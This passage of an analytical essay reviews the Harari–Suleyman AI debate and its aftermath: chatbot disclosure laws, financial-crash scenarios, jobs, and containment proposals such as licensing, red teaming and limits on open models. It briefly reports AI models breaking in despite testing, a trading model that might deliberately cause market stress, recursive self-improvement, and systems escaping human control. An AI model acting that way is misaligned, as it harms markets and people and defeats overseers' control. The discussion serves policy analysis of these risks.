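Most of the newer American laws have a different purpose. In May 2025, New York passed the first state law on AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. According to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), it requires companies to tell users at intervals that they are not communicating with a human, and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counts eleven states with laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. The EU's AI Act also has a disclosure rule.

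The American rules vary widely. The Utah details below come from the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and the rest from another firm, ZwillGen.

| What the law requires | Where |
|---|---|
| Sellers disclose the AI if a consumer asks; regulated professionals disclose it at the start of high-risk conversations | Utah |
| Disclosure even if no reasonable person would be misled | Colorado, Georgia, New York, Rhode Island, Washington |
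| A reminder to all users every three hours | The same five states and Connecticut |
| Reasonable measures to stop the bot from claiming to be human | Connecticut, Washington |

Washington State's AI companion chatbot law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers only systems that create a "sustained human-like relationship" with a user and excludes customer-service bots, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). Connecticut's companion chatbot law took effect on 1 October 2026, as the law firm Wiley notes in *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*.

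These laws bind identifiable companies. They partly address Harari's worry about intimacy, though the *Nature* experiments suggest that disclosure alone will not make a chatbot much less persuasive. The laws do very little against an anonymous operator running a thousand political accounts, which was the main threat in the film.

### A crash that nobody understands

Harari thought that people paid too much attention to stories in which AI makes a lethal virus and kills everybody. He asked Minton Beddoes and Suleyman to imagine an economic disaster instead. In his scenario, an AI that understands finance better than most bankers invents a new class of financial instruments whose mathematics is too complicated for any human to follow. The instruments earn billions of dollars and then bring down the world economy, and no president or finance minister can work out what is happening.

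He said this had nearly happened already, in the 2007–08 financial crisis. He had trouble remembering the products' name, but he seems to have meant collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in slices. The riskiest slice takes the first losses, and the safest loses money only if many loans fail together.

A pool of two loans shows what went wrong. Suppose each loan has a 10 per cent chance of default, and the safe slice pays out unless both default. If the loans are independent, the chance that the safe slice loses money is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If they always default together, it is 10 per cent. With a correlation of *ρ* between the defaults, it is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, so a correlation of one half gives 5.5 per cent. Larger pools are even more sensitive to correlation. With five loans and a slice that loses money only if all five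 default, the risk is 0.001 per cent if the loans are independent and still 10 per cent if they always default together.

A financial product can be ruinous even when people can understand it. Anyone can follow the mathematics in this example, but banks and rating agencies misjudged how many American borrowers would default at once if house prices fell across the country.

Harari also said that nobody regulated these products because nobody understood them, apart from a handful of mathematicians. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by the US Congress, gave a different account in its January 2011 report. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who ran the agency that oversees futures trading, suggested regulating privately traded derivatives. These include credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default and were used by banks to build many CDOs. The Treasury and the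 Federal Reserve opposed her, and in 2000 Congress passed a law that largely prevented such regulation. The commission called that law a key turning point towards the crisis. It also criticised the Federal Reserve for failing to set proper standards for mortgages, which are not hard to understand. Regulators had warnings and legal powers, but several of the most senior believed that markets would police themselves.

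But the same report supports Harari on why people buy what they do not understand. Investors relied on credit ratings, yet the rating agency Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Investors could easily come to rely on an AI with a good record as they relied on Moody's.

### Harari's 2026 version

Minton Beddoes interviewed Harari again for The Economist in August 2026, soon after talking to Elon Musk. Musk had predicted that AI would take over and that money would disappear within ten years. Harari agreed about money, according to El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), and thought that the world might have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028. But Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Harari* (2026) reports that he complained that the people leading the AI revolution call it inevitable to escape responsibility.

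The Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), gives Harari's new account of finance. He argues that money is a way for strangers to trust each other, and that people have kept inventing more complicated forms of it, so that few now understand the bond market. AI can do such calculations easily, so he expects people to hand it more and more financial decisions, and expects it to devise instruments far more complex than stocks and bonds. Humans will then be like cows, whose lives depend on cheques and shares they cannot understand. In a crash, the government's advisers will pass on the AI's recommendation without being able to explain it.

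This fills a gap in the 2023 version, which did not explain how an AI would gain so much influence over finance. Minton Beddoes then challenged this by asking whether people would lose all faith in such a system if it collapsed, as in 2007–08 but on a larger scale. Harari called this the key question and said that trust might move from humans to AI. He thought this was already visible in people who distrust bankers but trust the algorithms behind cryptocurrencies, and in people who distrust journalists but get their news from social media algorithms.

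Neither example answers her question. Harari described cryptocurrency as, in essence, money created by AI, but Bitcoin runs on fixed rules that people wrote and anyone can read. Scrolling through a feed is weak evidence that people trust the algorithm that arranged it. She had also asked what would happen after a crash, when the AI had just lost everyone's savings. If no human could run the system any longer, people might keep obeying the AI out of dependence rather than trust.

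### What regulators worry about

Markets have already had a small crash of this kind. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within an hour, largely because trading programs were reacting to one another. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. The damage was slight, and exchanges later tightened the rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. These rules work even if nobody knows the cause, which makes Harari's scenario somewhat less worrying, but they don't help with losses that build up unseen for years.

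The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that many firms might rely on the same few AI models and so make the same mistakes together, as with the two loans. It also said that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and then act to make stress more likely, a possibility absent from Harari's version. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI.

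In a survey that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, 46 per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because they had bought it from someone else. This resembles the ignorance in Harari's scenario, but British finance had delegated far less to AI than he described, with only 2 per cent of uses involving fully autonomous decisions.

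### Jobs

Minton Beddoes, an economist by training, doubted that AI would destroy all jobs, because that prediction assumes a fixed amount of work to be shared out. Economists call this assumption the lump-of-labour fallacy.

Suleyman expected no significant threat to jobs for 10 to 20 years. He found the effect over 30 to 50 years very hard to predict, because people had recently been sure that AI would never be creative or show empathy, and had been wrong about both. He did not think full employment was the point of civilisation. Much work is exhausting drudgery, and he wanted to produce more with less and then use taxation to manage the transition. One of his reasons was that population growth would "explode" over the next century, which is wrong. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s at a little over ten billion, about a quarter more than in 2023.

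Harari agreed that jobs were unlikely to vanish altogether within a few decades. But he was worried about the transition, and said that Hitler came to power because of three years of 25 per cent unemployment. Germany's official rate was roughly 15 per cent in 1930, 23 per cent in 1931 and 30 per cent in 1932. These average 23 per cent, close to his figure.

It is more doubtful that unemployment brought Hitler to power. Unemployment in the United States also reached about 25 per cent, in 1933, and American democracy survived. Gary King and colleagues found in a 2008 study of the German election results that the unemployed turned more to the Communists than to the Nazis, who gained most among people who had work but were poor, such as small shopkeepers and farmers. Mass unemployment can endanger a democracy, especially a young one with powerful enemies, but it does not always destroy it.

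Harari also argued that new jobs might appear in California while Pakistan or Guatemala lost its textile industry, and he could not imagine the American government taxing Californian companies to retrain Pakistani textile workers. Suleyman had no answer to this in the film, and it is the best objection to his hopes for redistribution. Textiles are an odd example, though, because language models are better at office work than at sewing. For now, call-centre jobs in India and the Philippines are at greater risk.

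The early evidence on jobs is mixed. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford published a study of American payroll records covering the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other work since late 2022. Two months later, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT. Both findings can be true, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. The studies also predate the AI agents of 2026, which can finish far longer tasks.

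Suleyman now expects change much sooner. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks in computer-based professions such as law and accounting within 12 to 18 months. Automating tasks need not abolish jobs, but this is very hard to reconcile with his earlier prediction of 10 to 20 years without a significant threat to jobs. If he is right, Harari's worry about a fast transition becomes much more pressing, and governments have had little time to arrange the taxes Suleyman was counting on.

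### A second conversation

The two men met again in *On the Eve of Abundance*, a video dated 18 November 2026 in The Humanist Review's issue on abundance and scarcity. Microsoft, which employs Suleyman, publishes the review, so one speaker again had close ties to the publisher. According to the introduction, they discuss whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. In 2023 Suleyman had focused on abundance, and Harari on a world too complicated to understand.

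Eight days later the Turkish website El Yazmaları published *Harari ve Suleyman'ın Yapay Zekâ Beklentisi* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Marxist attack on the pair. T. Emre Kalaycı argues that bourgeois history-writing and monopoly capital share an ideology. That poorly describes Harari and Suleyman's 2023 exchange about jobs, in which Harari doubted that the owners of AI would ever share their profits with the workers it displaced.

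## Containment: which limits were proposed and whether they can hold

Suleyman's remedy for these dangers was containment, the subject of *The Coming Wave*. He defines it as the power to restrain a technology, and to shut it down if necessary, during development or use (reprinted in Rowe, *FROM THE PAGE*, 2025).

Minton Beddoes thought the word "containment" must remind Harari of George Kennan, the American diplomat who argued in the 1940s for confining Soviet power. Kennan wanted to check a rival state, whereas Suleyman (2024) wrote in *Containment for AI* that he wanted a balance of power between humans and their tools. He took the breadth of the effort from Kennan. According to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he thought keeping control of AI would take the same kind of long-range plan as the Cold War.

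### The dilemma and the ten steps

The dilemma in the book's subtitle is that spreading a powerful technology and restricting it are both dangerous. If AI and synthetic biology spread unchecked, a small group could do as much damage as a state. But a government could stop the spread only by watching its citizens closely and leaving the technology in very few hands, which risks tyranny.

Suleyman made containment harder to defend by arguing that the spread of technology is close to a law of history. In his 2024 essay, he wrote that Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and about 1,000 fifty years later. He considered nuclear weapons only a "very partial and uneasy exception".

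The book's own examples of unintended harm include a better exception. Refrigerator makers damaged the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons, and governments ended nearly all production of these chemicals under a 1987 treaty. That was containment by Suleyman's definition, but it was much easier than containing AI because manufacturers had affordable substitutes.

The book ends with ten steps. Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours went through them with Suleyman in *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023). In brief, they are:

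1. Fund technical safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. Audit what AI models can do.
3. Gain time by controlling the supply of advanced chips.
4. Bring critics in to help build the systems.
5. Give AI companies purposes besides profit.
6. Teach governments enough to regulate AI, partly by having them build it.
7. Negotiate treaties against the most dangerous capabilities.
8. Create a culture in which laboratories admit failure.
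9. Build a public movement that demands control.
10. Make all these measures reinforce one another.

Diplomatic Courier, a foreign affairs magazine, called Suleyman's steps "generally sensible". In *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review, Mitcham and Fuchs called many of them "deeply naive and unrealistic". They noted that Suleyman spends three-quarters of his book arguing that containment is impossible, then declares that it must be possible. They also thought the Apollo program was the wrong model, citing the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty.

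Nelson's distinction is useful, but it counts against some of the steps more than others. Technical safety research is at least partly an engineering problem, and money and talent can speed it up. Persuading rival governments to obey the same limits is much more like ending poverty. Mitcham and Fuchs asked whether any conceivable body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development worldwide, and Suleyman had none to offer. He acknowledged in the book that no "we" existed to carry out his programme and proposed to build one. In his 2024 essay he called containment a "first critical step" rather than a final answer. This claim is more modest, but it still leaves open who would enforce containment.

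### Open testing and flight recorders

In The Economist's film, Suleyman began with red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out whether it will, for example, produce racist text or help someone make a chemical weapon. He wanted developers to do this publicly. Companies now red-team their models routinely, and two government bodies, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute, test some models before release. These bodies depend largely on the companies' consent, and the public mostly sees summaries.

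Minton Beddoes objected that "you can't pressure test for everything in advance". Suleyman answered with the precautionary principle, the rule that a risky step should wait until people understand its harms. He accepted that this would mean giving up some benefits for a few years. His answer works for dangers that people can name beforehand, but she had asked about abilities that nobody expects. Claude's break-ins in 2026 support her objection, since Anthropic had tested the models and still missed how badly they could behave.

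Suleyman took his next precedent from aviation. A flight recorder stores an aircraft's data and the pilots' conversation, and after a serious incident the lessons are shared with competitors all over the world. He thought AI developers should likewise have to share the weaknesses they find.

Parts of such a system now exist. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the EU imposes a similar duty. These reports go to officials rather than competitors. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, calls for legal certainty so that companies can exchange what they learn from incidents. Aviation also has state investigators who do not work for the airline, whereas Anthropic investigated its own incidents first and brought in METR afterwards.

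Suleyman also wanted AI kept out of election campaigns. He told Wiblin that a chatbot should not even explain the difference between two candidates, and that the big providers should forbid campaign use in their terms of service. He knew that people would use freely downloadable models anyway, but hoped to make the practice a little harder and perhaps taboo. The industry adopted a weaker limit in February 2024, when twenty technology companies, including Inflection, promised to combat deceptive election content but left campaigns free to use AI for other purposes.

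### Licences for autonomy and self-improvement

Suleyman proposed the strictest limits on autonomy and on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI updates its own code, sets its own goals and acquires more resources. He compared these limits to the licensing of nuclear suppliers and to the rules that require banks to check who their customers are. In his view, a company that wanted to experiment with these capabilities should expect audits, a licence and independent oversight.

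Suleyman's call to limit autonomous AI is in tension with his forecast that AI will be able to build a product business, which requires autonomy. He could consistently predict autonomous AI and ask governments to license it first, but governments did not require licences. Companies including Microsoft, where Suleyman works, now sell autonomous agents as ordinary software.

Self-improvement has also begun in a limited form. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had sped up part of the software used to train Gemini, the model the agent runs on, cutting Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, meaning that AI was speeding up AI development. That is weaker than the closed loop Suleyman described, in which the AI also chooses the goals. But OpenAI thought it might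 become the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI wanted yearly independent audits and, eventually, compulsory government tests of the most capable models before release, but it did not want the testers to be able to block a release. In 2023 the company had openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. It therefore retreated from Suleyman's position as the capability he feared came closer.

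The United States ended up with something close to licensing, although an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes two cases that followed. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, which returned on 1 July. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had to wait until July for approval of a broad launch.

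The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government had no formal tests or agreed thresholds to base it on.

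The government has roughly the power Suleyman asked for, but without the audits and independent oversight. Unlike nuclear operators, AI companies cannot read the rules they have to meet. The episode also illustrates the other side of his dilemma, that the power to restrict AI can be abused. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that a president could secretly favour one company or give his own party early access to a model. It has no evidence that this happened, but secrecy would make such abuse hard to discover. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, subject to disclosure and court review.

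### Risk tiers and a climate panel

Suleyman praised the EU's AI Act, then a draft, as a sensible, risk-based framework. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets conditions for high-risk ones, such as software that selects job applicants. Most other uses face few obligations or none. Suleyman said the Act had been in draft for three and a half years, though the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, less than two and a half years before the debate.

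The Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from August 2026 |
| Most high-risk uses | Originally August 2026; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 |

The EU AI Act does not ban autonomy or self-improvement in AI, though Suleyman implied that its approach would rule them out. The Act mostly regulates what people use AI for, and a general-purpose agent has no single use. After the debate was filmed, lawmakers partly filled this gap by adding duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about half the amount commonly estimated for GPT-4. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control.

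Suleyman also proposed an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with "investigatory power" to establish the facts about AI. He said he would give its experts complete access to his company if they were impartial, and he expected many competitors to do the same.

Two initiatives now do part of this work. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, against American opposition. Both review existing evidence, and neither can demand a company's records. They resemble the IPCC, which assesses published research and has no power to investigate anyone. Suleyman was asking for something closer to the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy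 Agency, and no such body exists for AI.

### Models that anyone can download

Suleyman had no solution to Minton Beddoes's example of an angry teenager who uses a downloaded model to shut down a hospital. Anything useful becomes cheaper and easier to use, he said, so over two to four decades "the destiny of this technology" had to be proliferation. He cited desktop machines for synthetic biology, which people could buy without oversight for about $20,000.

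He thought open models were then a year to a year and a half behind the best private ones. The gap has since narrowed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with publicly available private models. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a private model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days.

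Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity, the skill that matters most for the hospital. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so open models are further behind the companies' best models than these figures show.

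A licence that binds only the leading companies would therefore delay the teenager by three to ten months. Hospitals could use that time to fix weaknesses in their software, if they get the stronger model first. But the delay is far too short for a treaty, and governments cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

Suleyman told Minton Beddoes that he was a "huge fan" of open source as it stood in 2023. In the same month he told Wiblin that he feared it "in 20 years' time", when downloadable models might give individuals the power of organisations or even states. He thought this would take models 100 to 10,000 times larger than those of 2023, but he expected a thousandfold increase within three years, so by his own figures the danger could begin around 2026. He also agreed that a critic was "absolutely spot on" in comparing his plan to stopping the rain by catching it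 in one's hands.

In the summer of 2026, Washington "debated a ban" on open models "and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, although developers lose control once they publish the weights. The third step in Suleyman's book, restricting exports of advanced chips to China, had already been American policy for almost a year when the film was made. The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed anyway, and a Chinese model now leads among open models. The gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions, but they gained less time than Suleyman's plan needed.

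### Rivals, institutions and the willing

Harari thought humanity could find ways to contain AI if it faced the threat together, but he said containment "becomes almost impossible" when countries are divided and in an arms race. Minton Beddoes asked whether it was sensible for a country to rule out a capability if the other side would not.

Suleyman replied that the West had to establish its values and stand by them, and that it could not join a "race to the bottom" by taking a risk just because others did. He admitted that this did not solve the problem of rivals who go ahead anyway. He pointed to UN talks on autonomous weapons, which he said had barely produced a definition in over 20 years. The talks had begun in 2014, but he was right that they had achieved little.

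He was more hopeful about restraint at home. He said London had no autonomous drones flying around, and society did not yet have self-driving cars, although they worked fairly well. The point about cars was already out of date in San Francisco, where a month earlier regulators had let two companies charge for driverless rides around the clock. Society had kept these cars off the road only until they worked well enough to sell.

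Events in 2026 give Harari's objection some support. In May President Trump withdrew a draft of the executive order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American firms in their race with China, according to Just Security. But in June his government took Anthropic's best models off the market for almost three weeks, so the race evidently did not outweigh all its other concerns.

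Harari had little faith in fixed rules and wanted "living institutions", outside the companies, that could understand new developments and react quickly. They would need skilled people, money, technology and the public's trust. He said that only the developers understood what was happening at the time, while most governments seemed clueless and universities had far fewer resources. When Minton Beddoes asked whether people could create such institutions, he said he didn't know.

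Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI are the closest attempts so far at the kind of institution Harari wanted. They have far more expertise than governments had in 2023, but OpenAI argued in June 2026 that CAISI still needed permanent legal status, enough funding, better pay for specialists and secure computers. Trust is probably harder to build, and an unpublished framework does not help. Harari also relied on fixed rules more than he suggested. His ban on fake people is one, and an institution would need such a rule before it could decide how to apply it.

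Harari and Suleyman ended by agreeing on a coalition of the willing, in which countries adopt limits without waiting for everyone else. Harari said they hadn't agreed about much, but he agreed completely on this. A ban on bots that pose as people would protect the societies that adopted it even if other countries refused.

That is a good argument for rules that mainly benefit the country adopting them, such as limits on drones or facial recognition. It is much weaker for limits on self-improvement or dangerous open models, because one country outside the coalition can put all the others at risk. Even if every Western government had banned open-weight models in 2026, people could still have downloaded the Chinese model Kimi.

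### The builder who asked for limits

Suleyman told Minton Beddoes that he kept building AI because the technology was coming anyway and he could contribute most by showing how to build it safely. He had told Wiblin that powerful models would be no less likely without him, but that taking part had given him a seat at the White House when seven companies signed voluntary safety commitments in July 2023.

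Wiblin's listeners had asked whether Inflection was speeding up the race Suleyman wanted to slow, since it planned to train a model with 10 to 100 times GPT-4's computing power. Suleyman denied it, because he thought the main danger was the spread of power rather than the existence of larger models. A commenter replied that only four or five companies were in the race, and that a chief executive worried about extinction would at least try to arrange a joint slowdown first. This reply is strong because the companies might still have been able to slow down together, even though any one company's departure may well change little.

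Suleyman offered Inflection's chatbot Pi as proof that safety was possible. He said in the film that it did not "fall victim to any of the jailbreaks", meaning attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards, and he invited listeners of Rob Wiblin's podcast to send him any that worked. No public independent test confirmed his claim, and it is very hard to believe. In May 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute reported that all the models it had tested, which it did not name, remained highly vulnerable to basic attacks. Pi may still have been unusually cautious for its time.

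Inflection was a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh social aims against profit, as Suleyman's fifth step recommends. In March 2024 he and most of the staff moved to Microsoft, which reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Running Microsoft's consumer AI business gave him more influence over how people use AI, but the move made his plan for a safety-minded independent laboratory look fragile.

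In November 2025 Suleyman announced a team at Microsoft to build "humanist superintelligence", very advanced AI that stays within limits and serves people. He wanted systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, rather than an unlimited and highly autonomous machine. This fits his call for caution, but it fits less well with his complaint to Wiblin two years earlier that the "obsession with superintelligence" had distracted from practical risks.

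A month later Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might escape human control. If the company keeps that promise, it will do what he asked the whole industry to do in 2023. It would have to accept falling behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic if they went ahead, and no licensing law yet requires them to stop.
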